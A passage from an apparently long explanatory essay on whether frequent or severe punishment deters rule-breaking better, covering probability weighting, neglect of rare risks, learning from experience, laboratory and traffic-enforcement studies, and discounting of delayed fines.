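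To bring it back, al-Nowaihi and Dhami join three Prelec functions into one "composite" function. The middle piece has α below 1, as before. For the smallest probabilities they use the more general form w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α) with α above 1, which makes the weight fall towards zero much faster than p. The third piece covers probabilities near 1, where people treat almost certain events as certain.

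Suppose the lowest piece has α = 2 and β = 0.145. It then replaces the middle piece below a probability of about 1.5 per cent, and the person underweights probabilities below about 0.1 per cent. The weighted felt losses of the three schedules become 57, 180 and 1, instead of 57, 262 and 3,240. This person overweights a 1 per cent chance but nearly ignores a chance of one in 10,000.

The best evidence for this pattern comes from insurance. In the 1970s Howard Kunreuther and colleagues offered people insurance against losses of different sizes and probabilities while keeping the expected loss constant, just as the three schedules keep p × f constant. They set premiums below, at and above the expected loss. In each case, far fewer people bought insurance when the probability fell below a certain level, even though the possible loss was larger. A risk-averse person who maximises expected utility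 would insure fully at a premium equal to the expected loss, however rare the loss. Overweighting makes the low demand even harder to explain, because *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2005) shows that people with a standard weighting function would insure fully against sufficiently rare losses even at premiums above the expected loss.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi also rely on the behaviour of drivers. By their account, running red lights causes about 260,000 accidents a year in the United States. Avner Bar-Ilan calculated from Israeli data that a driver gains at most one minute by running a light, and that the added risk of death alone should deter any risk-neutral driver who values their life at more than 69.4 days. This implies an added risk of death of about one in 100,000 each time. No court or police force imposes the penalty of a crash, so reluctant juries,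 unpaid fines and the public's sense of fairness, which might explain why severe legal penalties fail, cannot explain why drivers run red lights.

They add that only 10 to 20 per cent of American motorists wore seat belts voluntarily before 1985, that people use mobile phones while driving, and that few American women were examined for breast cancer until two well-known women, Betty Ford and Happy Rockefeller, had mastectomies.

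These cases are weaker evidence than the insurance experiments because nobody told the drivers or patients the odds. Drivers who overrate their skill have a false belief about p, but they may correctly weigh the probability they believe. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami mention overconfidence as a possible reason for not wearing seat belts. Years of driving without an accident could also lead people to underestimate the risk, which is a matter of learning, not weighting. Drivers also get some value from using a phone, and seat belts are a nuisance. Participants in the insurance experiments knew the probability and the loss, so neglect is a more natural explanation for their choices.

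The composite function also has more parameters than Prelec's, and the theory does not fix the probability at which neglect begins, which is the most important number for an enforcer. If people ignore chances below one in 100,000, neglect hardly restricts a tax authority, but if they ignore anything below one in 100, many actual audit rates would not deter them. A threshold fitted to decisions about flood insurance may not hold for decisions about tax.

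Not everyone ignores small risks. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite insurance experiments in which some people focus mainly on the probability and disregard a loss if it is unlikely enough, while others focus mainly on the size of the loss. They think most people disregard unlikely losses, but a severe penalty may still frighten the others a great deal.

### The lowest detection probability that still works

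The composite function does not overturn the Becker result if penalties have no upper limit. Its weight is tiny at small probabilities but never zero, so a large enough felt loss can always offset it. With the numbers above, a fine of about 115 million at p = 0.0001 would deter as much as the first schedule. At one in a million, the fine would have to be about 4.5 × 10^15. No enforcer could collect such sums, so the result fails for any penalty that people could actually suffer.

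A person may instead treat any probability below a threshold t as exactly zero. If p is below t, the weighted loss is zero for every finite penalty, and the person violates whenever there is something to gain. To deter this person, the enforcer must keep p at or above t, however severe the penalty. If t is 0.001, that takes at least 10 checks on 10,000 occasions, at a cost of 100. The third schedule has only one check, so it doesn't deter this person even with a fine of a billion.

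A neglect threshold does not depend on the gain from the violation or the kind of penalty, unlike the minimum probability set by a limit on felt loss. Overweighting small probabilities lowers that minimum. In the earlier example, it falls from 5 per cent to about 0.45 per cent for someone with α = 0.65.

Whether people ignore a small probability also depends on whether they consider violations one at a time or together. At p = 0.0001, someone thinking about a single violation may dismiss the risk. Over 1,000 violations, the chance of at least one penalty is about 9.5 per cent, which someone thinking about the whole series might well notice. A per-violation threshold is therefore incomplete without an account of how people group their decisions.

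An enforcer will usually face some people who overweight a small chance of a penalty, some who weigh it about right and some who ignore it. In a study of choices between lotteries, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2019) sorted participants into three types and classified 38 per cent as prospect-theory types, whose choices depend mainly on probability weighting.

Suppose 10,000 people each have one opportunity to gain 100 by doing harm of 110. Of these, 6,000 take every probability seriously, 2,000 ignore anything below 0.001, 1,500 ignore anything below 0.01, and 500 ignore anything below 0.1. A check costs 10, as before, and the fine is always high enough to deter everyone who takes the threat seriously. Leaving out any burden of risk for now, the costs are as follows.

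| Detection probability | People who violate | Cost of checks | Net harm from violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 40,010 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 20,100 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The cheapest policy sets the detection probability at 0.01, which is 100 times the rate in the third schedule, and it still leaves 500 people undeterred. If more people overweighted small probabilities, the enforcer could reduce the fine, but that would not make up for the people who ignore the threat. How far the enforcer can cut p depends on how many people ignore small probabilities and on their thresholds for doing so.

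Counting the burden of risk makes frequent checks even more attractive. Suppose everyone has logarithmic utility and wealth of 20,000. At p = 0.01, a fine of about 7,900 deters the people who take the threat seriously. The other 500 treat the risk as zero and violate, and about five of them will pay the fine. Bearing the risk costs the 500 about 10,500 in total, on top of the fines the state can expect to collect from them. This raises the total cost of the policy to about 16,500, so it is now cheaper to check one violation in ten and deter everybody.

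### False beliefs about the chance of detection

So far everyone has known p, but outside the laboratory few people know how often a tax office audits or how likely a burglar is to go to prison. Ulen and McAdams (2008), in *Behavioral Criminal Law and Economics*, review two habits that could distort people's guesses. First, people are too optimistic about themselves. When researchers asked couples applying for a marriage licence how likely they were to divorce, the typical answer was zero, although about half of American marriages end in divorce. Second, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they tend to think that murders and car accidents kill more Americans than diabetes and stomach cancer.

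Optimism makes people underestimate p, while memorable cases can make them overestimate it. A very severe penalty may attract publicity that a small fine would not, which could make rare punishments seem more common than they are. But not everyone will hear of these cases, and those who don't may never consider the risk.

Errors in people's estimates of the probability of detection can weaken the case for severe penalties even if they cancel out on average. Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992), in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, conclude that when people observe this probability imperfectly, it may be best to use lower penalties and spend more on enforcement.

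For example, suppose a third of people guess p correctly, a third guess 0.005 too low and a third guess 0.005 too high. Under the first schedule, they estimate the expected penalty at 120, 118.8 and 121.2 respectively, so nobody violates for a gain of 100. Under the second schedule, the same errors produce estimates of 120, 60 and 180, so the third who guess too low violate, even though the average guess is correct.

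The enforcer could raise the fine to just over 20,000 to deter the optimists as well, if people can pay that much. But the pessimistic third would then expect a penalty of 300. They would refrain from acts worth 250 to them even if the harm were only 150, which would be a loss to society. A higher fine multiplies every error in p, so the same penalty deters some people too little and others too much. More frequent checks with a lower fine bring people's estimates closer together.

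This argument depends on the size of the errors at low probabilities. If everyone misjudged p by a constant factor, say by half or double, halving p and doubling f would leave each person's estimate of the expected penalty unchanged. The swap does damage only if errors shrink less than proportionally as p falls. That seems likely for very small probabilities, since few people can have a good sense of the difference between one chance in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

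Even people with accurate beliefs may face different probabilities of being caught. *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* considers this case. If the enforcer cannot tell who is hard to catch before paying for an investigation, the best penalty may again be below the maximum.

### What people infer when checks are hidden

An enforcer can announce a fine, but the rate of checks is often hard to see, so people may infer p from f. They might infer from a severe penalty that the authorities take the offence seriously and are watching closely. Someone who has read Becker might instead infer that the authorities want to save money on checks.

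*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) tested this in a pre-registered online experiment with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another member chose the detection probability from five levels between 25 and 85 per cent, with higher levels costing more. If the taking was detected, the charity received its points and the taker paid a penalty of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. The potential taker saw the penalty but not the detection probability.

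In one version of the experiment, the person in charge of detection also chose the penalty. In another, the third member of the group chose it, and in a third, a computer drew it at random. Before learning the actual penalty, each potential taker guessed the detection probability for each of the four possible penalties and could earn a bonus for a correct guess.

Higher penalties went with higher detection probabilities when people chose the penalty, but not when the computer drew it at random. The potential takers' beliefs did not follow this pattern. Between the lowest and the highest penalty, their average guess of the detection probability rose by about three percentage points in the two versions where people chose the penalty and fell by about five in the random version, but these differences between versions were not statistically significant.

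Expected detection was flat on average, but potential takers disagreed considerably. About 34 per cent expected more detection with higher penalties, 33 per cent expected less, 20 per cent expected no change and the rest showed no clear pattern. Both inferences about the enforcer's motives therefore seem common, and they roughly cancel out.

Higher penalties still reduced taking. Friehe and colleagues' estimates imply that, when a separate person set the penalty, someone who expected little detection would take the points with a probability of about 74 per cent at a penalty of 100 and about 32 per cent at 1,300. People responded to the severity they could see, even though it gave them little information about detection. The drop fits the average payoffs. At a penalty of 100, taking gains points on average unless the detection probability exceeds 94 per cent, and no probability that high was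 available. At 1,300, taking loses points on average once the probability exceeds about 54 per cent.

The experiment is limited evidence about rare checks, because its lowest detection probability was 25 per cent, each group played only once, and about two thirds of the participants were students. Still, it shows a problem for any enforcer who relies on hidden checks. Extra checks cost money at once but deter nobody who doesn't know about them, and a higher penalty will not reliably make people aware of them. For the same reason, an enforcer could cut its hidden checks without an immediate rise in violations, but the saving would last only until people learned, from their own experience or other people's, how rarely anyone is penalised.

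## What do people do when they learn the chance of punishment from experience?

Someone who doesn't know how often an enforcer checks can learn a little by breaking the rule and seeing what happens. Psychologists call choices based on this kind of evidence decisions from experience. In decisions from description, people are told the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The evidence that people overweight small probabilities comes mostly from decisions from description. People who learn the odds from past outcomes often act as if rare events were even rarer than they are, so a severe penalty that is rarely imposed may deter them very little.

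### The same gamble, described or sampled

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students at the Technion, an Israeli technical university, to choose between pairs of options. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen, one for each option. Each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that button's option. Pressing was free, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for money. In four of the six problems, one option was a gamble and the other was a sure amount.

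| Certain amount | Gamble | Took the gamble when described | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Gain 3 | 80% chance of gaining 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Gain 3 | 10% chance of gaining 32 | 48% | 20% |

The first row resembles a choice between obeying a rule at a cost of 3 and violating it with a 10 per cent chance of a fine of 32. Most students who read the odds paid the 3, while most who sampled chose the gamble, although it lost slightly more on average.

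Attitudes to risk can't explain the difference, because students were randomly assigned to read the odds or to sample. Sampling led students to take the gamble more often in the first and third rows and less often in the other two, so it didn't simply make them bolder. In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome counted for less.

Most students had seen too few outcomes to judge the probabilities properly. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times for each option. In the problem with a loss of 32, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than its true probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did.

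Small samples are more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of some event. About 285 people will see the event exactly twice, the correct proportion, while 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never. The average across all 1,000 people still matches the true probability. In their experiment, 78 per cent of the samples contained the rare event less often than its probability implied.

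Students also gave more weight to their later draws. The average payoffs in the first half of a student's draws predicted 59 per cent of final choices, while those in the second half predicted 75 per cent. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so this habit reduces its influence even on people who have seen many outcomes.

The pattern also appears when people choose repeatedly and every choice has consequences, as for someone often tempted to break a rule. In the experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who had learned from their own outcomes chose a risky option with a rare, large loss 79 per cent of the time.

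### How a small sample hides a rare penalty

People may base each decision on a few remembered occasions and do whatever worked best on those. Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence*, an account of research at the Technion, applies this idea to rule-breaking. In this view, people soon forget about a heavy but rare punishment because the few occasions they remember seldom include one.

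Suppose someone recalls five past violations at random and violates again if those five brought a net gain on average. The chance that none of the five led to a penalty is 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent, at a detection probability of 0.01, and 3 per cent at 0.5. The next table applies this rule to the three schedules and to three others with the same expected penalty of 120. The gain from a violation is 100, as before.

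| Detection probability | Severity | Chance of recalling no penalty | Chance of violating again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 133 | 0.001% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 240 | 3% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 600 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 59% | 59% |
| 0.01 | 12,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 1,200,000 | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The rarest checks are nearly useless, but more frequent checks don't always deter more. At p = 0.5, each fine is only 240, so a person fined twice in five violations still makes a profit of 20 and carries on. At p = 0.2, a single fine of 600 wipes out the gains from all five. Deterrence jumps like this because the example assumes that everyone remembers exactly five occasions. If some people recall three and others nine, deterrence changes more smoothly with the probability, but a moderate probability and fine may still have no clear advantage over a somewhat lower probability and a larger fine.

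Once the fine exceeds 500, one remembered penalty is enough to stop this person, so raising the fine further has no effect. At p = 0.01, the chance of violating again is 95 per cent whether the fine is 12,000 or 12 million. Unlike someone with a neglect threshold, this person doesn't necessarily ignore small probabilities on principle, and would take the fine very seriously if they remembered one.

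An enforcer facing such people should check far more often than the Becker result suggests. Suppose there are 10,000 opportunities to commit a violation, each violation does a net harm of 10, each check costs 10, and the fine is just over 500. The total cost of checks and violations is lowest, at roughly 46,500, when the detection probability is about 0.33. At a probability of 0.01, the checks cost only 1,000, but the violations bring the total to about 96,000.

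The calculation assumes that everyone has past violations to remember, so it doesn't apply to someone considering a first offence. It also doesn't account for people learning different things from their experience. If 100 people each violate five times, with a 1% chance of being fined each time, about 95 will never be fined and will learn that violating is profitable. The other five or so will have paid a fine of 12,000. They may stop violating for good and so never find out that they were unlucky (the hot stove effect).

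### Missing information or a different way of weighing it

People who learn the odds from experience might give a rare penalty too little weight because they haven't seen it, or because they treat odds they've experienced differently from odds they've been told. An enforcer needs to know which, because better information would help only in the first case.

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes of the gap in one experiment. These were sampling bias (samples contain too few rare events), people's dislike of unknown probabilities, the difference between reading a percentage and watching a series of outcomes, and imperfect memory. Participants evaluated gambles based on virtual decks of cards. Some read the proportions of the colours in each deck, while the rest learned about the cards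 by sampling, in one of four versions of the task.

Sampling bias was the only one of the four that produced a statistically significant gap on its own. Whenever the samples matched the true proportions, people overweighted rare events, just as they do with stated odds. A second analysis, which estimated probability weighting functions, found signs of a smaller gap that sampling bias could not explain.

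Cubitt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the size of the gap ranges from very small to very large across experiments. Some studies even find that people overweight rare events more after sampling than after description, so learning from experience does not always make people dismiss rare events.

For a rare penalty, however, a representative sample is almost impossible to collect. At p = 0.01, a person must break the rule 69 times to have an even chance of being punished at least once. At p = 0.0001, it takes about 6,900 violations. Sampling is also free in the laboratory, but outside it anyone fined 12,000 has to pay it.

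### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, applied this question to enforcement in four studies with 816 participants, some of them students and others recruited online. Participants had many opportunities to earn extra money by reporting a false result. In the first stage, nobody verified the reports. In the second, participants learned that the experimenters would check a random sample of reports and fine them for each false one in the sample. One group faced frequent checks with small fines, and another faced rare checks with large fines. The expected fine was the same in both.

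In all four studies, frequent, small fines reduced violations more than rare, large ones. The difference was greatest among people who had cheated most in the first stage, when there were no checks. These are the people an enforcer would most want to influence. Risk aversion can't explain these results, because it would make rare, large fines deter more.

Teodorescu and colleagues also tested whether the severe policy would work better if the fine was announced in advance. Participants knew how large the fine was but not how often the checks took place, as is often true of real laws. Frequent small fines still worked better. According to Technion Canada, this is because the heavy fine deters people at first, but the effect soon wears off.

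Announcing a fine may still make people more cautious, even before they have seen anyone pay it. In the experiments reported in *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, participants learned the odds by sampling but knew from the start that a rare bad outcome existed. They were more reluctant to gamble than participants in earlier sampling experiments, and this knowledge is one of the paper's two explanations for the difference.

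Frequent fines had a larger advantage when checks were rarer, and the advantage disappeared at moderate probabilities of inspection. This fits the small-sample account. According to Technion Canada, if the authorities check fewer than 10 per cent of violations, raising that share by only a few percentage points can reduce violations drastically. In the five-memory model with a fine of 12,000, the chance of violating again is 95 per cent when the detection probability is 1 per cent, 77 per cent when it is 5 per cent, and 59 per cent when it is 10 per cent.

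People may also fail to connect a rare penalty with the act that caused it. In one experiment in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, 94 young adults did a task in which one action could lead to an attack that took some of their points. One group faced a 10 per cent chance of an attack that took 40 per cent of their points, and the other faced a 40 per cent chance of one that took 10 per cent. The expected loss was the same, but the probability significantly affected how people learned to avoid the harmful action. Someone who breaks several rules a day and receives one large fine a year could have the same difficulty working out what to change, unless the fine names the offence.

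Teodorescu and colleagues recommend more inspections for violations that recur among people who are not criminals. Frequent checks cost more than rare ones, so this policy is cheaper overall only if the harm prevented would have cost more than the extra checks.

### Punishing the first violations gently

An enforcer with a fixed capacity can sometimes make punishment frequent by concentrating it. Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, consider an enforcer who can punish at most M of N potential violators. Obeying costs each person C, and the fine F is somewhat larger than C. If the enforcer picks violators at random, there are two stable outcomes. When everyone else obeys, a lone violator is certain to be fined, so everyone keeps obeying. When everyone else violates, the chance of a fine is only M/N, so everyone keeps violating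 as long as F is less than C × N/M.

The enforcer can rule out the second outcome by raising the fine, much as Becker's argument suggests. Or it can announce that it will punish the first M violators. Nobody then wants to be first, even if the fine is only slightly larger than C. This works as long as people decide one after another and can see what others have done.

Erev and colleagues tested the idea on 80 students who knew none of this. The students were in groups of four, and each pressed one of two unmarked buttons in each of 200 rounds. The left button always gave 1 point. The right button, which stood for breaking the rule, gave 3 points, or nothing if the computer punished the choice. In one condition, the computer punished one violator per round. In the other, it punished each of the group's first 200 violations and would have punished none after that.

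Students chose the right-hand button, which was the violation, 67 per cent of the time in the first condition and 8 per cent in the second. The enforcer could punish each group up to 200 times in both conditions, but used more than 190 punishments per group in the first and an average of only 56 in the second. In the second condition, early punishments stopped most violations, so no group reached the limit.

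Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, make the same argument for crime in general. If potential offenders respond strongly enough to the threat, a higher probability of punishment can tip a population from many violations to few, and so reduce the total amount of punishment. The usual comparison holds the number of violations fixed, so it leaves out this reduction.

Erev and colleagues counted only punishments, and their laboratory computer detected every violation automatically. In practice, finding violations is often the expensive part. They acknowledge that an enforcer may be unable to promise to punish every early violation when monitoring is expensive, as it is for taxes.

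Erev and colleagues used simulations to show how much the policy depends on detection. They varied the probability of detection while holding the expected fine at 3 points. The simulated agents usually chose the option with the higher remembered value. That value combined the average of all past outcomes with the average of a small sample of past rounds, which always included the latest one.

| Probability of detection | Fine | Violations when punishment is spread evenly | Violations when early violations come first |
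|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 77% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 62% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 60% | 54% |

At a detection probability of 0.1, concentrating punishment on early violations hardly helps, because most violators escape even at the start. When punishment is spread evenly, larger and rarer fines do slightly better. In that case, the enforcer has only one punishment per round to share among the violators it detects, so violators who are likely to be detected may still be unlikely to be punished.

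Erev and colleagues also tried the policy in real exams, in seven courses with two exam rooms each. Supervisors normally drew a seating map at the start. The map could later support a serious charge of cheating, but drawing it distracted them from watching the students. In one randomly chosen room per course, they drew the map 50 minutes later, which left them free to respond to the first attempts with a look, a warning or a move to another seat. In all seven courses, students in the room with the later map reported less cheating than students in the other room. The improvement was easy to make, but the evidence for it is students' impressions of their neighbours' honesty. Erev and colleagues did not measure cheating directly or count the warnings.

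### Experiments in which severity deters more

Other laboratory experiments support the opposite conclusion. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, asked 139 students at the University of Queensland to decide in each of 30 periods whether to comply with a regulation. They knew the cost of complying, the probability of an inspection and the fine, all of which changed from period to period. They were paid for one period, drawn at random at the end.

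Friesen compared periods in which the expected fine and the cost of compliance were the same but the inspection probability differed. When complying cost more than the expected fine, so that only a risk-averse person would comply, six of ten comparisons showed significantly less compliance with the higher probability and lower fine. Two showed no significant change, and two showed a rise, though only one was significant. On average, raising the inspection probability by one percentage point while lowering the fine to match reduced the chance of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point.

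Becker's theory predicts this for risk-averse people. In separate lottery choices, 83 per cent of the students were risk averse, and those who chose more cautiously complied more often. When complying cost less than the expected fine, most comparisons showed no difference, as one would expect if few students were risk seeking.

But at the lowest probabilities, making fines larger and inspections rarer did not consistently increase compliance. With an expected fine of 4 dollars and a compliance cost of 5 dollars, 33 per cent of students complied at an inspection probability of 0.2, 49 per cent at 0.4, and 17 per cent at both 0.6 and 0.8. With an expected fine of 2 dollars, compliance was about the same at 0.1 as at 0.2. If students had strongly overweighted small stated probabilities, the rarest inspections should have deterred most in both cases. Friesen's main result therefore depends largely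 on comparisons between moderate and high probabilities.

Another laboratory experiment, with 125 participants, tested the effect of uncertainty about the enforcement policy itself. Participants chose whether to speed on each of 30 imaginary trips. Keeping to the limit paid $0.60, and speeding paid $1 minus any fine. Under one policy, a third of speeders were caught and fined $0.90. Under the other, two thirds were caught and fined $0.45, so the expected fine was $0.30 under both. Participants sped significantly less when they knew only that each policy had an even chance of applying than when they knew which one was in force.

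An enforcer might therefore deter more people at no extra cost by keeping them uncertain about enforcement. But these participants knew both policies in full and were unsure only about which one applied. Drivers who have no idea how often the police check must judge from their own trips, and if checks are rare, most of those trips will have ended without a penalty. Uncertainty could then make these drivers more willing to break the rules.

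Participants in this experiment also voted on which policy to face, and 61 per cent voted for the rarer, larger fine (a 60 per cent chance of paying about $0.83) over the more frequent, smaller one (an 80 per cent chance of paying about $0.63). Participants were much more likely to speed when the policy they had voted for was in force. Some may have picked the policy they thought they could more easily escape.

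### Does the source of the odds explain the conflict?

Friesen's students knew the probability of inspection, while the participants in Teodorescu's studies had to learn it. An obvious explanation is that people overweight the small probabilities they read about and underweight the ones they experience. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites an experiment with stated odds in which 83 per cent of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. An enforcer who relied on this result alone would choose rare, severe penalties, which in practice tend to work less well than frequent, gentle ones.

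The experiment by Hertwig and colleagues is the best evidence for this explanation, because the two groups differed only in how they learned the odds. Learning them from experience doubled the share of students who risked a loss of 32, an effect large enough to reverse a comparison between two enforcement policies.

The speeding experiment supports it in another way. If people who know the odds have no need to learn from experience, a recent fine should make little difference to them. Participants who had just been fined sped on the next trip 80 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for those who had just sped without being fined. The difference was not statistically significant, but participants varied a lot. For 39 per cent of them, the two rates differed by more than 25 percentage points; some sped more after a fine and others less.

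Friesen's experiment and Teodorescu's also differed in the probabilities they used, not only in how participants learned the odds. Friesen used inspection probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and many of her clearest results came from the upper half of that range. Teodorescu and colleagues found that frequent checks had the greatest advantage at low probabilities and none at moderate ones. At moderate probabilities, their participants had no reason to underestimate the chance of a fine by much, since even a few decisions would usually have included one. Comparing similar probabilities therefore removes part of the apparent conflict. Even then, severity had an advantage in Friesen's experiment and neither policy had one in Teodorescu's, which risk aversion among people who knew the odds could explain.

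A stricter test would give people the same rule, fines and inspection probabilities, and vary only whether they read the probability or learned it from experience. It would include probabilities of 1 per cent and below as well as moderate ones. Hertwig and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for simple gambles, but neither Friesen nor Teodorescu and colleagues made it for enforcement.

The findings of Cubitt and colleagues also suggest that people's response to a rare penalty may depend mostly on whether their evidence includes the penalty in the right proportion, and less on whether they read about it or experienced it. If so, a well-publicised inspection rate could restore some of the deterrent effect that a rare penalty loses when people learn from experience.

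But most people who regularly violate a published rule know the official rate and also keep seeing their own violations go unpunished. *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* points out that the simple pattern of overweighting rare events after description and underweighting them after experience cannot predict what people do when they have both. Teodorescu's studies with an announced fine come closest to this situation. Experience seems to have mattered more than description in those studies, but the participants did not know the probability.

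### What drivers learn from a speeding ticket

*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) uses several years of records from automated speed cameras in Říčany, a town just outside Prague, to study how drivers respond to real fines. The cameras recorded the speed of every passing car, so the data include later trips by more than a million cars, whether or not they were speeding. Drivers were ticketed at 14 km/h above the limit, and the fine rose from about $40 to $85 at a higher threshold. Neither the fine nor insurance premiums depended on earlier tickets, so getting a ticket did not change what a driver would pay for speeding again.

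Cars just below a threshold are very similar to cars just above it, except that those above it receive the ticket or the larger fine. Comparing the two groups, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, therefore isolates the effect of the punishment. Dušek and Traxler found that a ticket reduced the share of trips above the speed limit from 30 to 20 per cent and the chance of another ticket by 70 per cent. More than doubling the fine had no statistically significant further effect on average, although it did reduce speeding when conditions favoured driving fast.

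An event study, which compares the same car before and after its ticket arrives, gave estimates almost identical to these results. Drivers slowed down immediately and were still driving more slowly two years later.

This persistence doesn't fit well with the idea that people soon forget a punishment. But a fixed speed camera catches almost everyone who passes it fast enough, so drivers can learn from a single ticket that the camera exists and works. They don't need to remember a series of outcomes to act on that. The study is therefore good evidence that people respond to learning about frequent, reliable detection. A driver caught by a random check that catches one speeder in 10,000 would learn much less about the chance of being caught on the next trip.

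Drivers also learned less than they could have. Most of those who slowed down settled slightly below the speed limit, even though the cameras ignored speeds up to 14 km/h over it. Dušek and Traxler call this coarse updating, meaning that a ticket makes people expect a penalty for any speed above the limit. Experience made these drivers overestimate the risk of driving slightly too fast, so a first penalty can have the opposite effect to a long series of unpunished violations.

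The best estimate of the effect of larger fines comes from *Should the Punishment Fit the Crime?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2022), which uses about 1.69 million speeding citations that the Florida Highway Patrol issued between 2007 and 2016. Officers can reduce a fine by writing down a lower speed than they measured, and nearly a third of all citations are for exactly nine miles per hour over the limit, just below the speed at which the fine rises by $75. Some officers reduce fines often and others hardly ever, so a driver's fine depends partly on which officer happened to be on duty.

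Goncalves and Mello used each officer's strictness towards other drivers to estimate the effect of a harsher fine. Among drivers stopped on the same beat and shift, an officer's strictness was unrelated to the drivers' past offences and other predictors of reoffending. This supports comparing drivers stopped by strict and lenient officers, although officers were not randomly assigned to drivers. Raising the fine by $125 reduced the chance of another traffic offence in the following year by 1.6 percentage points. A 10 per cent higher fine cut reoffending by about 0.7 per cent. The effect on speeding offences alone was nearly twice as large, but still small.

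The effect varied widely between drivers. Those most likely to receive a harsh fine were the least deterred by it, while the effect on those least likely to receive one was about three times the average. Goncalves and Mello estimate that giving the same number of harsh fines to different drivers could reduce overall reoffending by 4 to 7 per cent. The gain would come mainly from giving harsh fines to drivers who were less likely to reoffend in the first place, which many people would think unfair.

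Both traffic studies measure specific deterrence, the effect of a punishment on the person who receives it. Becker's argument concerns general deterrence, the effect of a penalty that everyone faces in the future, so neither study directly tests the trade-off in his result. In Florida, drivers given harsh and lenient fines faced the same penalties for their next offence, so a fully informed driver would have had no reason to behave differently after a harsher fine. Drivers who respond little to an unusually large past fine could still respond much more to a new law that doubles all fines.

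*Regulation enforcement*, a study of American mines between 2004 and 2009, comes closer to testing general deterrence because it examines how mines reacted to the threat of inspections and penalties, rather than the corrections they made after receiving one. Higher penalties did not improve safety while the inspection rate stayed the same, but accidents fell significantly once inspections also increased. The study does not show whether the extra inspections would have worked as well under the old penalties, so frequency and severity may have reinforced each other.

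### Penalties too rare to test

None of this evidence extends to a detection probability of 0.0001. At that rate, an experiment as large as Teodorescu's, with 816 people making 100 decisions each, would produce only about eight penalties, even if everyone broke the rule every time. More than 99 per cent of the participants would never be penalised. Their behaviour would show how people act when they have seen no penalty, but eight cases are far too few to measure how people respond to being penalised.

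Laboratory experiments can't reproduce severe penalties either. Friesen's largest fine was 20 Australian dollars, and even outside the laboratory, the higher camera fine near Prague was about $85. Someone who loses 12,000 out of 20,000 may remember it for life. An account that assumes people recall every past occasion equally easily could therefore underestimate the effect on that person, though it would still be right about the 99 out of 100 violators who escaped.

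People could also learn something from what happens to others, but at p = 0.0001, even someone who knows the outcomes of 1,000 other people's violations will probably not know of a penalty. Publicity may make a rare penalty seem more common than it is, but these experiments and traffic records do not show how long that effect would last among people who kept breaking the rule without being punished.

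## How do discounting and present bias change the result?

A person who knows the chance of a penalty and weighs it correctly may still take it lightly because it lies in the future. Economists distinguish two forms of this. With steady discounting, each period of delay multiplies the value of an outcome by the same factor δ, which is below 1. With present bias, a person multiplies everything that comes later by one further factor β, also below 1, however long the delay. If u₀ is what happens now, u₁ what happens one period later and so on, someone who does both values the whole series as

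u₀ + β × (δ × u₁ + δ² × u₂ + δ³ × u₃ + …).

Ericson and Laibson (2018) write in *Intertemporal Choice* that researchers now ask which models best explain departures from steady discounting, and no longer focus on whether steady discounting alone describes people accurately. This formula is one of the simplest of those models.

### A fine that comes later

If a fine falls due T years after the violation, a risk-neutral person feels an expected penalty of β × δ^T × p × f. The factor β × δ^T doesn't depend on p or f, so it shrinks the expected penalty by the same proportion under all three schedules. With a δ of 0.74 and no present bias, a two-year delay reduces the expected penalty from 120 to about 66, and a person who stands to gain 100 violates under every schedule. To deter them, the enforcer needs fines of about 365, 18,300 and 1.83 million under the three schedules.

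Halving p still requires doubling f, and the rarest check is still the cheapest. But if people have limited wealth, the penalty reaches the most they can pay at a higher detection probability than before. For the risk-neutral violator with only 20,100 to lose, a two-year delay raises the lowest usable detection probability from about 0.5 to about 0.9 per cent.

Present bias works the same way here. With a β of 0.7 and no steady discounting, the expected penalty of 120 feels like 84 at every p, so the enforcer must raise it to about 143 to deter a gain of 100.

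### Plans to obey that fail

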